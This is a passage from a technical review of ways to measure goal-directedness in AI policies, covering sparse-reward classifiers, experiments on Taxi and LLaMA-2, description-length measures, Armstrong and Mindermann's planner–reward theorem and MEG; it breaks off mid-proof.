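*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* considers the extreme case, in which only one transition has a reward. It argues that many policies would then score 0, because in strongly connected environments, where every state is reachable from every other, most policies are not optimal for any reward that sparse. This is right if the reward is positive. An optimal policy must then take the rewarded transition and, from every other state, return to it as fast as possible. If the fastest way back is always unique, each choice of rewarded transition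 has only one optimal policy, so at most 40 of the 1,048,576 policies in the larger environment can be optimal for any such reward.

But the rewards are drawn from the range −1 to 1, so half of them are penalties. When the only reward is a penalty, every policy that avoids it is optimal, and any deterministic policy avoids most transitions. In the larger environment, a policy avoids 30 of the 40 transitions, and when the penalty is on one of those 30, the policy ties with three quarters of all policies. The two fractions cancel, so the penalties alone give every policy a score of one half. The same holds for any number of states, as long as each state has the same number of actions and at least two. No policy therefore scores 0 when the single reward can be positive or negative.

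In the two-state world, greater sparsity has the opposite of the desired effect. The table gives scores against UPS with a discount factor near 1.

| What has a random reward | Seek A | Seek B | Always stay | Always move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four transitions (URS) | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Three transitions | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0 | 1.21 |
| Two transitions | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.17 | 1.33 |
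| One transition | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| One to four, equally likely (USS) | 1.27 | 1.27 | 0.17 | 1.30 |
| One state, or both | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the row with one transition, only "seek A" is optimal if the reward is for staying in A, and only "seek B" is optimal if it is for staying in B. If the reward is for leaving either state, the best policy is to leave, come back and leave again, which is "always move". "Always move" is therefore the only optimal policy for two of the four possible rewards, and each seeker is for one. A penalty for staying in a state leaves "always move" tied with one of the seekers, and a penalty for moving leaves "always stay" tied with one. Adding these up gives 1.5 for "always move", 1 for each seeker and 0.5 for "always stay".

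The measure was meant to distinguish a system that seeks something from a device that presses "move" whatever happens, but it gives both the same score. The ranking can still be defended, because a system rewarded only for leaving A does have a goal, and it achieves that goal by shuttling back and forth, like the courier who returns to the depot for parcels.

Rewarding states instead of transitions reverses the result. If being in A has a positive reward, "seek A" is optimal, and if it has a negative reward, "seek B" is. Neither "always move" nor "always stay" is optimal in either case. The scores are the same whether one state or both have a reward, so sparsity makes no difference in this world once the reward depends only on the state. Sparsity could matter more in larger worlds, but here whether "always move" counts as goal-directed depends on whether the reward is assigned to states or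 transitions. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* leaves that choice open, listing state-action and state-based rewards as alternatives.

The ratio of USS to URS does even worse. "Always stay" is optimal when both moves carry a penalty and nothing else has a reward, which happens under USS but hardly ever under URS with a discount factor near 1. Its ratio therefore grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, while the seekers' ratio is about 0.9, so this measure of reward sparsity ranks a policy that never moves above policies that seek a place.

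### Ten thousand random environments

Xu and Rivera relied on the classifier for environments with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. They generated 10,000 deterministic environments, each with a self-loop, or staying action, in every state. In half of them they drew a sparse reward and solved for an optimal policy, and in the other half they drew the policy at random. The classifier had to predict which half a policy came from without seeing the reward.

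They tried a small neural network and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. They used three kinds of features. The first was the raw policy, the environment's transitions and the discount factor. The second was how many steps the policy takes to enter a loop and how long the loop is. The third was how many states are directly reachable from those the policy visits, which they call out-arrows, and whether the policy takes self-loops.

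Self-loops predicted the label best, followed by out-arrows and then distance to a loop. Combining features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network did no better than the logistic regression. Policies from USS and URS tended to take fewer self-loops than random policies and visit states with more out-arrows, though the researchers have only weak confidence in this.

Xu and Rivera connect these features with power-seeking. Alexander Turner and colleagues had earlier defined the power of a state as, roughly, the reward an optimal policy can expect from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. States with more options tend to have more power, and under certain conditions optimal policies tend to move toward them. Xu and Rivera take the match as a sign that their measure tracks properties expected of goal-directed agents. The evidence is weak because they trained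 the classifier to separate optimal policies from random ones. Finding known features of optimal policies mainly confirms that the training worked.

The self-loop feature also has a limitation, which the two-state world shows. "Always move" takes no self-loops, the seekers take one each, and "always stay" takes two. Under URS with a discount factor near 1, policies take 0.71 self-loops on average, compared with 1 under UPS. A logistic regression fitted only to this count would give higher scores to policies with fewer self-loops, so it would rank "always move" above the seekers, while the exact scores rank it below them. The count carries more information with ten states than with two, but a classifier that relies on it still favors policies that keep moving to some degree, whether or not they are moving toward a goal.

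Their results also show how much the method depends on the environment. They drew each action's transition probabilities at random, so any action could lead to any state, then drew 10,000 rewards and found the optimal policy for each. The policies were spread almost evenly, with the most common one appearing between one and three times, and making the rewards sparser did not change this. Random deterministic environments without guaranteed self-loops gave a similar but slightly weaker result.

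If these environments also had ten states and four actions, an even spread would produce about 48 repeated pairs in 10,000 draws, so we would expect the most frequent policy to appear two or three times by chance. The test would have revealed a policy with a score in the thousands but probably missed one with a score of ten. Still, the result fits with Harwood and colleagues' theorem that every deterministic policy is equally likely to be the only optimal one when the environment itself is random. An unstructured environment has no neighbouring places or long routes, so heading for a goal looks much like any other list of actions. All scores are then close to 1, and the measure avoids calling every policy goal-directed only because it doesn't single out any.

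The researchers also trained classifiers to tell USS from URS, but the features and architectures they used failed. Xu and Ngo report in the post that this did not surprise them much, because USS and URS had very similar scores in these environments. They were a little surprised that the classifiers handled the other two comparisons. These results are compatible, since two groups of policies can both look different from random ones and still look alike. They suggest that sparsity may show only in extreme comparisons, such as rewards on all 40 transitions against a reward on one, or in more complicated environments.

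### The taxi test

The next experiment used Taxi, a small game in OpenAI's Gym collection in which a taxi picks up and drops off a passenger. It has 500 states and 6 actions. Xu and Rivera write that solving exactly for optimal policies was no longer practical, so they trained policies with Q-learning, which builds a table estimating the value of each action in each state.

They trained 50 tables on URS rewards and 50 on USS rewards, for 10,000 episodes each. Both kinds of reward now depended on the state instead of the transition, and under USS only five states (1%) had a reward noticeably different from zero. Because the choice between states and transitions matters so much in the two-state world, the taxi results do not directly extend the earlier ones. From each table they took the policy that always chooses the action with the highest estimate. They then trained 40 graph neural networks,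 which can take the layout of the environment into account, to tell the URS policies from the USS policies.

The networks succeeded, with a test loss below 0.2 after enough training. The harder part was finding out what they had learned, and for that the researchers gave them policies of other kinds:

- policies trained on the game's own reward, which is +20 for a delivery, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off and −1 for any other step;
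- policies that add Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible futures before each move;
- trained policies in which the researchers had replaced about half of the actions that leave the taxi where it is.

The researchers expected the game's policies to look fairly sparse and the search-based ones to look more goal-directed. Instead, the classifiers rated the game's policies as strongly URS. They rated the search-based policies about the same, but with less confidence. The policies with fewer standing actions looked even more like URS, which surprised the researchers. Their suggested explanation is that a taxi can collect its large reward only once, when it delivers the passenger, whereas a policy trained on a random state reward can collect that reward repeatedly. They call this explanation incomplete and the generalisation tests inconclusive.

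The ratings depended on settings unrelated to the policy under test. Raising the share of states with a reward under USS from 1% to 10% moved all the test policies significantly closer to the sparse end. Classifiers with a higher test loss tended to score the search-based policies lower than the policies that the search was built on.

The classifiers failed one test. Xu and Rivera randomly changed 70 to 80 actions in trained taxi policies, so that the taxi got stuck in loops and no set of values without immediate payoffs could justify its choices. This incoherence, in Wentworth's sense, should have lowered the score, but the ratings stayed about the same. The ratings also didn't change when the researchers swapped actions so that a policy still stood still wherever it had before. They conclude that the classifiers were measuring something else, such as how often a policy stays put.

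They then ask whether Wentworth's definition is the one at fault. They reason that, for a long-term goal, the estimated value of an action should be close to the discounted value of the best action in the next state, so the gap between the two should shrink during training. In their test the gap grew. But in a fully trained table this gap is simply the immediate reward, and every step in Taxi gives a reward or penalty of at least 1. If the table starts with zeros, as is usual, the gap has to grow from 0 to at least 1 in size wherever training succeeds. The growing gap therefore reflects Taxi's rewards and penalties at every step, and gives little reason to doubt the definition.

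### The language model test

The last experiment moved from small environments to LLaMA-2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023. Xu and Rivera wanted to know whether a classifier could recognise sparse training from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. A positive result would matter to them because of a speculative argument. Ordinary pre-training gives a very dense signal because it corrects the model on every token, a unit of text. If dense signals tend to produce capable systems without goals, developers could teach a model what people want before giving it any goals of its own.

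They fine-tuned copies of the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The dense version learned from its errors on every token, while the sparse versions learned from their errors on one or ten randomly chosen tokens. They trained classifiers on activations from the dense version and one sparse version, then tested them on models fine-tuned on Orca Math, another set of mathematics problems. The classifiers ranked the three kinds of model correctly, from one-token training as the sparsest to dense training as the least sparse. Accuracy exceeded 70% for dense training.

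They also tested a model trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The classifier labelled it sparse about 66% of the time, a result they call preliminary.

The analogy with sparse rewards is loose. If the tokens are chosen at random, the average loss over all possible choices equals the dense loss, so both versions push the model towards the same predictions. One-token training is noisier and provides less information per text. A sparse reward in an MDP, by contrast, changes which policy is best. The classifier could be detecting how noisy the training was, and its success on a second dataset does not rule this out, since the noise was present there too. Xu and Rivera warn that it may be fitting quirks of their fine-tuning process, and they had not tried other kinds of model.

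Rajcic and Søgaard criticise the step from sparsity to goal-directedness. They write that methods like this one take common examples of goal-directed systems and hope that the classifier generalises from them. Their question about the tennis match applies here too. Sparsity favours the narrower goal, because a reward for winning within an hour is non-zero on fewer outcomes than a reward for winning. More basically, the test lacks independent examples of goal-directed and aimless language models. Xu and Rivera list this lack of ground truth among their limitations, and note that a classifier should not just measure how well a policy performs, because that would assume that successful training produces goals.

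### Work since 2024

Later studies of language models, such as the one by Everitt and colleagues, fix the task in advance instead of sampling rewards. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which cites Xu and Rivera, does the same. It also trains probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's activations, to recover where the model represents itself and the goal on the grid and which moves it plans. The researchers can then check the agent's actions against its own representation of the grid, which sampling rewards does not allow.

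One of its experiments shows that a fixed reward can miss an agent's preference. The researchers put a key in a grid without a door, where it had no use. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another grid, the key lay on one of two equally short routes to the goal, and the agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs. Both routes are optimal, so the share of optimal moves shows little of this preference. It was 76.0% with the key and 74.3% in a matching grid without it.

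Rewards drawn at random over squares would include some for reaching the key, so a measure that samples them could in principle count heading there as goal-directed. It would still have to distinguish an agent that wants the key from one that habitually walks towards objects named in its instructions, and both could make the same moves on this grid.

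## Charging for the complexity of the reward

The number of non-zero entries in a reward only roughly measures its complexity. A more direct approach is to penalize a reward for the length of its description. It is still possible to construct a reward for any policy by copying the policy into it, but most of these rewards have long descriptions because they have to contain the policy.

### Counting the bits

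The description length of something is the number of bits it takes to write it down in a fixed language. Suppose a system moves on a grid of 40 cells, the size of CliffWorld but without the wind and the cliff, and has four possible moves. Specifying a deterministic policy takes two bits per cell to pick one of the four moves, or 80 bits in total. A reward for being in one particular cell can be specified by identifying that cell, which takes $\log_2 40$, or about 5.3 bits.

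Describing the reward copied from a policy takes the 80-bit list of moves and a short instruction to reward them. Anyone who has the reward can also read the policy off it, so the two descriptions are about equally long.

Some policies can be described more briefly than by listing their moves. "Always go right" takes only a few words to state, although its list has 40 entries. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of an object, such as a policy, is the length of the shortest program in a chosen programming language that outputs it. Most policies cannot be shortened much. There are $2^{80}$ policies but fewer than $2^{70}$ programs shorter than 70 bits, so fewer than one policy in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than its 80-bit list.

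By the same counting, a limit on the reward's length can exclude almost every policy. Suppose a measure allows only rewards of up to 20 bits, and the hypothetical agent settles ties between equally good moves by a fixed rule, so that each reward leads to one policy. There are about two million descriptions of up to 20 bits, so the allowed rewards lead to at most about two million of the roughly $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ policies. This count is the same whether the rewards depend on states, actions or histories. A limit on length also has an advantage over the restriction to states, which excluded the watchman's goal. It can allow that goal because his penalty for leaving a room unvisited too long takes only a few words to describe.

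### Rewards that cost too little

A limit on length does not exclude the zero reward, which is the shortest reward. Without the fixed rule for ties, every policy is optimal under the zero reward.

A penalty on reward complexity also doesn't rule out policies that have short descriptions themselves. The reward copied from "always go right" gives 1 for each move to the right. Specifying it takes two bits, enough to name one of four moves, while specifying a goal cell takes 5.3 bits. A measure that preferred the policy with the shortest reward would therefore rank a device that keeps pressing "right" above a system that finds its way to a particular cell.

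Both problems come from counting only the complexity of the reward. The observer should compare two complete descriptions of the behaviour: the policy itself, and the reward plus the bits needed to pick out the system's actual moves from those the reward leaves open. The zero reward leaves all four moves open in every cell, so the observer still needs 80 bits to specify the moves.

Suppose the system always takes a shortest route to the top right corner. The nine other cells in the top row and the three other cells in the last column have only one best move. In the remaining 27 cells, up and right are equally good. They are also equally good in the corner, where both run into a wall and leave the system in place. So 28 cells need one bit each to record which move the system makes. The table leaves out the few bits needed to label each kind of description.

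| Behaviour | Reward | Bits for the reward | Bits for moves left open | Total | Bits for the policy itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitrary | Zero | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Arbitrary | Copied | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Always right | For moving right | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Any shortest route to the corner | For the corner | 5.3 | 28 | 33.3 | 80 as a list |

Only the last system's reward saves any bits. But the 80 in the last row overstates the goal's advantage, because a direct rule such as "go up or right, whichever does not hit a wall" would also leave about 28 bits to specify. The system is a borderline case, like the thermostat. A maze may have no such simple rule, but a program containing the maze's layout and a method for finding the shortest path to the corner would still count as a direct description of the policy. This limits every measure that relies on program length.

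### Weighing agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a probability. A device gets a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its description in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Rewards can get weights of the same kind. The device hypothesis predicts the observed actions with the weighted average of all devices, and the agent hypothesis does so with the weighted average of agents pursuing each of the rewards. If $M_d$ and $M_g$ are the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to the actions, and the hypotheses start with even odds, then

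$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

Multiplying a weight by a probability is the same as adding their bits, so this is the table's comparison extended to all rewards and devices.

Orseau and colleagues point out that if the list of devices includes every program, it includes an interpreter for agents, a program that takes a goal and works out what to do. The description of an agent as a device is then longer than its description as an agent by at most the length of this interpreter. They suggest a "speed prior", which also penalizes a program for its running time, so a device that has to plan for a long time before each move gets a large penalty.

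This creates the opposite problem. The agent hypothesis incurs no complexity penalty for planning, so if every device can also be represented as an agent, the measure may classify everything as an agent. "Agents and Devices" suggests penalizing reward complexity more heavily, for example with $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$.

We ignore running time and apply the doubled penalty to the 40-cell grid. For an arbitrary policy, the device has weight $2^{-80}$ and the copied reward only $2^{-160}$. For "always go right", the weights are $2^{-2}$ and $2^{-4}$, so the device has four times the weight. The penalty for the corner reward rises from 5.3 to 10.6 bits, but that reward still has far more weight than the list of moves.

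The doubling also counts against systems with complicated goals. Suppose a system collects reward in an arbitrary set of the 40 cells. Specifying the set takes 40 bits, one per cell, and the penalty doubles this to 80. A list of all the system's moves also takes 80 bits, so even if the system pursues its goal perfectly, the agent hypothesis gets at best even odds against the list. Orseau and colleagues offer the factor of two only as an example, and their argument doesn't require that value.

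Their experiments use neither kind of penalty on rewards. The four balloons get equal weights, which amounts to two bits per goal. The penalty on a device builds up with each move. The first time a device meets a given situation, each of the four moves has probability 1/4. If it makes the same move again in that situation, that move has probability 2/5, then 1/2 the next time, and so on. A behaviour that needs many separate rules therefore gets a larger penalty than one that keeps reusing a few.

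The table shows the cost of each trajectory under the two hypotheses, measured as the negative natural logarithm of its probability. Lower is better.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | about 0 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | about 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | about 1 |
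| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | about 0 |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green | 64.5 | 30.3 | about 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The system that takes a detour to the blue balloon wastes almost half its steps but still counts as an agent. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the poor route. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" describes the wall-following system, so there is no need to say that it wants to avoid walls, although they admit that one might be tempted to.

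The random system gets a 92% probability of being a device because the formula considers only two hypotheses, and the device is the less bad of the two. Guessing each move with probability 1/4 would give a penalty of $100 \ln 4$, or 138.6, which is lower than the penalty for either hypothesis, so the 92% does not mean that anyone found a rule for the system's moves.

In the experiments, the fifth trajectory comes closest to penalizing a complicated goal. An agent limited to one goal explains it with a penalty of 92.1, which is worse than the device's. The 30.3 in the table is for an agent that may change goals, and each change at step $t$ adds about $\ln(t+1) + \ln 4$ to the penalty. At step 9 a change adds 3.7, whereas guessing a move adds only 1.4. An observer therefore cannot explain arbitrary behaviour by inventing a new goal at every step, because the changes would add more to the penalty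 than they remove.

None of the four goals is copied from a policy, so the experiments don't test the length weights where they matter most. A reward for turning at every step would account for the circling system as well as any device does. Whether the system then counted as an agent would depend on the length of the reward relative to the length of the rule.

### The simplest policy that does as well

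Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, an outline of a mathematical research programme on intelligent agents, takes the copied reward as one of the obstacles to a theory of which systems are agents. Her own measure compares the goal with policies that achieve it. Given a system's policy $\pi$ and a candidate goal, one looks for the simplest policy that does at least as well by that goal. The system gets credit if even this policy is much more complex than the goal. In the form that Xu and Rivera give, the measure is

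$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,M}\left(\min_{\pi' :\ \mathbb{E}_{M,\pi'}[U]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{M,\pi}[U]} K(\pi') - K(U, M)\right).$$

$U$ is a utility function and $M$ is a reference machine, in effect a programming language. $M$ determines the system's beliefs about its environment, with environments that have shorter programs on $M$ counting as more likely. The minimum is over all policies $\pi'$ whose expected utility is at least that of $\pi$, and "sup" means the highest value that any choice of $U$ and $M$ can reach or approach.

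None of the trivial rewards raises this score. Under the zero reward, all policies do equally well, so the simplest competitor is something like "always go right" and the score is about zero. Under a reward copied from $\pi$, $\pi$ itself is a competitor, so the minimum is at most $K(\pi)$, which is also roughly the complexity of the reward. Copying only half of the moves on the grid does not help either, since it halves the complexity of both the reward and the simplest policy that earns it. Because $\pi$ is always a competitor, no score can exceed $K(\pi)$, so "always go right" cannot score much above zero for any goal.

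This last property excludes more than button-pressing devices. A thermostat that reliably keeps a room warm also gets a low score, because its policy is short.

For small environments there is a tighter limit. If the environment is a known grid or maze, a program can take the reward, compute the best policy and follow it, and this program is only as long as the reward, the environment and the planning method together. If $M$ includes the length of the environment's description, the difference in the formula can never exceed the length of the planning method, however large the maze is and however well the system gets through it. Kosoy makes a similar point in reply to a comment, noting that when a utility depends on only finitely many time steps, the optimal policy has a finite description, which limits $g$.

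Her general setting avoids the ceiling because the system may be in any environment that a program can simulate, and no program can compute the best policy for beliefs that cover all these environments. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which has such beliefs and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. According to Xu and Rivera, AIXI scores infinity and random policies score close to zero.

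Every real system runs a program, though, and programs that plan can be short. A commenter under Kosoy's article describes an approximation of AIXI with a setting for how much computation it does. A fast-growing function can express an enormous setting in very few symbols. The program would be extremely good at pursuing its goal but only slightly longer than the goal, so the measure would give it a low score. The commenter offers this only as a heuristic argument. Kosoy agrees that the point is important and expects the version above to be only a toy model. She says a more realistic version would also count the computation a policy requires.

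A lock with a 20-bit combination shows why counting computation helps. The lock can check a combination but does not reveal the right one. A policy that opens it on the first attempt can store the combination, which takes 20 bits, or search the roughly one million possibilities in advance. The search program may be shorter than a program that stores and uses the combination. But if we add the logarithm of the running time to a program's length, the search adds about 20 bits too. The goal "the lock is open" is short and takes almost no time to check, so it now saves about 20 bits whether the policy stores the combination or searches for it. In general, goals that are easy to check but hard to achieve score well on such a measure.

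Penalizing the complexity of $M$ as well as $U$ matters because an observer could otherwise copy the policy into the system's beliefs instead of its goal. A system convinced that every move except "right" leads to disaster would always go right, whatever else it wanted. In an example by another commenter under Kosoy's article, an artificial reference machine puts three quarters of its weight on one particular environment. A policy that always takes the same action is then the best one for two quite different utility functions. The commenter meant this as an objection to Kosoy's conjecture that a highly goal-directed policy largely determines its utility function, but also notes that the policy is very simple, so it lacks the high score that the conjecture might require.

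Kosoy has also proposed a version that, as Xu and Rivera describe it, relies on simplicity priors, which are probability distributions that favour short descriptions. With such a prior over policies, one can replace the shortest competitor with the probability that a policy drawn from the prior does at least as well as $\pi$. A probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as ten bits. This compares the system with random behaviour in which simple policies are more common than complicated ones. On the 40-cell grid, a uniform draw produces "always go right" with probability $2^{-80}$, so a system that does this scores very high on the reward for moving right. A draw that favours short descriptions produces that policy often, so the same system gets only a few bits.

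### When the planner is unknown too

All these measures assume that we know how a system with a given reward would behave. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It studies how to infer what people want from what they do, and people make systematic mistakes. It therefore describes a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward and $p$ is a planner, a function that takes any reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

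Many pairs are compatible, so it seems natural to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this leads to absurd answers. Three degenerate pairs fit any policy:

- a planner that follows $\pi$ whatever the reward is, together with the zero reward;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with the reward copied from $\pi$;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, together with the negative of the copied reward.

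Armstrong and Mindermann prove that each of the three degenerate pairs is nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair. Applying the simplest pair's planner to its reward gives $\pi$, and a short additional program turns $\pi$ into any of the degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most $c$ longer than the simplest pair, where $c$ is the length of the additional program. They call a language reasonable if $c$ is small in it.

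Similarly, if a sensible pair $(p, R)$ fits, so does the pair with the opposite reward and a planner that does the opposite of what its reward recommends. This second pair is about as simple as the first, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

The proof does not show that the sensible pair is long. Armstrong and Mindermann support that claim with an informal argument, which they label a conjecture. To describe a human properly, the planner would need a lot of detail about biases. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner would have to get such differences right. Judgements about what is rational also vary between and within cultures, so choosing one decomposition adds information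 that is not in the policy. The argument is plausible for people but much less so for a program that finds shortest routes through a maze, where the sensible pair consists of a standard planner and the name of a cell.

Most goal-directedness measures fix the planner in advance, and none of these planners ignores its reward, which removes much of the problem. The copied reward remains a problem, because it makes $\pi$ optimal for a perfectly rational agent as well as for the greedy planner. But it has to contain all the information in the policy, while an ordinary goal no longer needs a description of the planner. On the grid, the copied reward takes 80 bits to describe, compared with 5.3 bits for a goal cell. Penalizing complex rewards therefore works again, except for simple policies such as "always go right".

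Reversing the reward still leaves the MEG score unchanged, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it. This matters less for measuring whether a system has any goal than for helping the system achieve its goal.

Assuming the wrong planner has a similar effect. Suppose a system wants to reach the corner but always stops one cell short because of a fault in its steering. A measure that assumes a competent planner will identify the neighbouring cell as the goal. This is the wrong goal, but the measure still correctly detects that the system heads for a particular place.

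Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to measures that compare a goal with a direct description. Orseau and colleagues use the term "device" for the planner that follows $\pi$ regardless of the reward. The theorem implies that this device is at most $c$ bits longer than the best combination of a planner and a goal. If a measure uses Kolmogorov complexity and also counts the planner's complexity, agents can therefore beat devices by at most a constant.

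Armstrong and Mindermann consider several ways around their result and reject them all. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the pair with the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's still allows the pair with the greedy planner. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but one can build others that split the policy between planner and reward. Counting running time does little, because the planner that ignores its reward takes no longer than $\pi$ itself. The greedy planner runs $\pi$ once for each possible action, which on the grid adds only $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits if time counts logarithmically. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this addition disappears if the planner can read the reward's program.

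Kosoy takes Armstrong and Mindermann to have argued that one cannot infer a utility function from behaviour alone, and she argues the opposite. Part of the disagreement is about what the inference may assume. Her measure compares policies by their expected utility, so it excludes planners that ignore their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about rationality or rewards that cannot be deduced from observations, and they think inferring preferences requires such an assumption.

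### The language decides small differences

Every length in this section depends on the programming language. Fernandez mentions the constant by which lengths in two languages can differ, which is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant is the same for all objects, however complex, but Armstrong and Mindermann stress that it can be arbitrarily large. For example, one could design a language in which the string "0" stands for any chosen planner and reward, and everything else takes a very long program. They note that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

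In the two-state world, the choice of language can lead to any verdict. The world has four deterministic policies, which a language could name with the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111. The designer decides which policy gets the one-bit name. "Seek A" may be the simplest policy in one language and tie for the most complex in another, though both languages are equally efficient.

On the 40-cell grid, the reward for moving right is 3.3 bits shorter than the reward for a cell because the code can refer to a move in all cells at once. A language that required a separate reward for each cell and move would reverse the order. Even the whole range from 0 to 80 bits is small for real programming languages. A 100-character translator between two languages, at eight bits per character, takes 800 bits, ten times as much as the longest policy on the grid.

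The constant matters less as environments grow. On a grid with a million cells, describing an arbitrary policy takes two million bits and describing a goal cell takes about 20, so an 800-bit translator barely changes the gap. Complexity penalties are therefore least reliable in the small environments where researchers can compute everything else exactly.

Orseau and colleagues note that the bias from the prior weights quickly disappears as the observer sees more behaviour. This is true when the competing descriptions make different predictions. But a policy and the reward copied from it always make the same predictions, so evidence never changes the odds between them. Those odds depend entirely on the prior weights, and so on the description language used to set them.

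Another drawback is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that outputs a policy, one would have to run every shorter program, but some never stop, and no general method can identify them all. Any program that outputs the policy gives an upper bound on the policy's complexity, but one usually cannot rule out a shorter program. Upper bounds on the complexities of the reward and the policy do not bound the difference between them in either direction.

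In Kosoy's measure, performance is uncomputable too. A commenter proposed searching all programs up to a certain size and copying the best performer. Kosoy replied that this fails because performance depends on expected utility over all computable environments. Xu and Rivera mention the search over all utility functions and all reference machines as a further obstacle.

In a small environment, a designer can replace Kolmogorov complexity with a fixed code, like the one that gave 80 and 5.3 bits, which makes the lengths easy to compute. But the code then determines which goals have short descriptions, because the designer chooses which cells, moves or regions get short names.

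## Fixing the target variables in advance

A designer who chooses how to encode rewards also decides, often unintentionally, which goals have short descriptions. MacDermott and colleagues ask the analyst to make a similar decision explicitly, by naming the features of the world that the system's goals might involve before computing MEG. The measure then covers every utility function on those features, however complicated, and no others.

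A footnote explains that without some restriction of this kind, a utility function can "overfit" to whatever a system does, and mentions penalising complex utility functions as an alternative.

### Every utility function on a few variables

MEG works on a causal model, which is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The model of the mouse has three variables: the side the cheese is on, the mouse's move, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The side affects the move, and both affect the outcome. The analyst picks out the decision variables $D$, here the move, and the target variables $T$. The score is

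$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D) = \max_{U \text{ on } T} \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the mouse's policy and the maximum runs over all ways of assigning a number to each value of $T$.

If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, this maximum is easy to find. MEG doesn't change if we add a constant to the utility function or multiply it by any number except zero. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that there are effectively three cases: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent. The first two have the same score because the multiplier can be negative, and indifference always scores 0, so one calculation is enough.

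The table shows the scores for three choices of target. As before, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The lopsided mouse always gets cheese on the left and gets cheese on the right with probability 0.6.

| Mouse | Target: getting the cheese | Target: the move | Target: the cheese's side and the move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Lopsided | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
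| Always left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the move is the only target variable, a utility function assigns one number to left and one to right. The mouse that always finds the cheese goes left half the time, so it gets the same average utility as a mouse that tosses a coin, and it scores 0. The mouse that always goes left gets the highest possible score.

When MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that deterministic policies score the maximum on their own actions, they assume a rich enough class of utility functions. The utility function has to depend on both the action and whatever the action responds to. The table's last column meets this requirement, and it is the only column where every deterministic mouse scores 0.69. The cheese's side would not work as the only target, because the mouse cannot influence it. A language model's text nearly meets the requirement on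 its own, because each word responds mainly to earlier words in the same text.

Target variables can reveal the move even when the move is not one of them. For example, the cheese's side and whether the mouse gets the cheese together reveal the move, just as a sequence of states can reveal actions. If the analyst chooses these two variables, a utility function that rewards getting the cheese on the left and missing it on the right gives "always left" the full score of 0.69.

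The choice of target variables matters for systems that follow instructions. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the target may include variables the system cannot influence, and that we can fully appreciate an instruction-following system's goal-directedness only if the target includes the instruction. For example, suppose three taxis each receive requests for one of ten equally likely addresses, one of which is the airport. Each driver makes one decision, which address to go to. The first taxi goes where the passenger asks. The second has a scrambled address book, so each request leads to a different wrong address. The third always goes to the airport.

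| Taxi | Target: destination | Target: request and destination | Target: whether they match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obedient | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Scrambled | 0 | 2.3 | 0.11 |
| Always to the airport | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

If the analyst names the request and the destination as separate target variables, all three taxis get the maximum score. If the only target variable is whether the two match, the measure separates the taxis properly, though the scrambled taxi still scores slightly above 0 because being wrong every time is a little unlikely by chance. But an analyst who chooses that variable has already decided that obeying is the goal worth testing for. The guard works here because that choice specifies nearly the whole utility function.

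### Moving the target closer to the decision

A system that wants something next month usually has to bring about something else first. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about such intermediate steps. Suppose the variables $S$ screen off the target $T$ from the decisions, meaning that once we know $S$, knowing the decisions tells us nothing more about $T$. Then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D) \le \mathrm{MEG}_S(D).$$

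The score cannot fall when the analyst replaces the target with variables that screen it off.

The proof turns any utility function on $T$ into one on $S$. Each value $s$ gets the average utility of the outcomes that follow from it:

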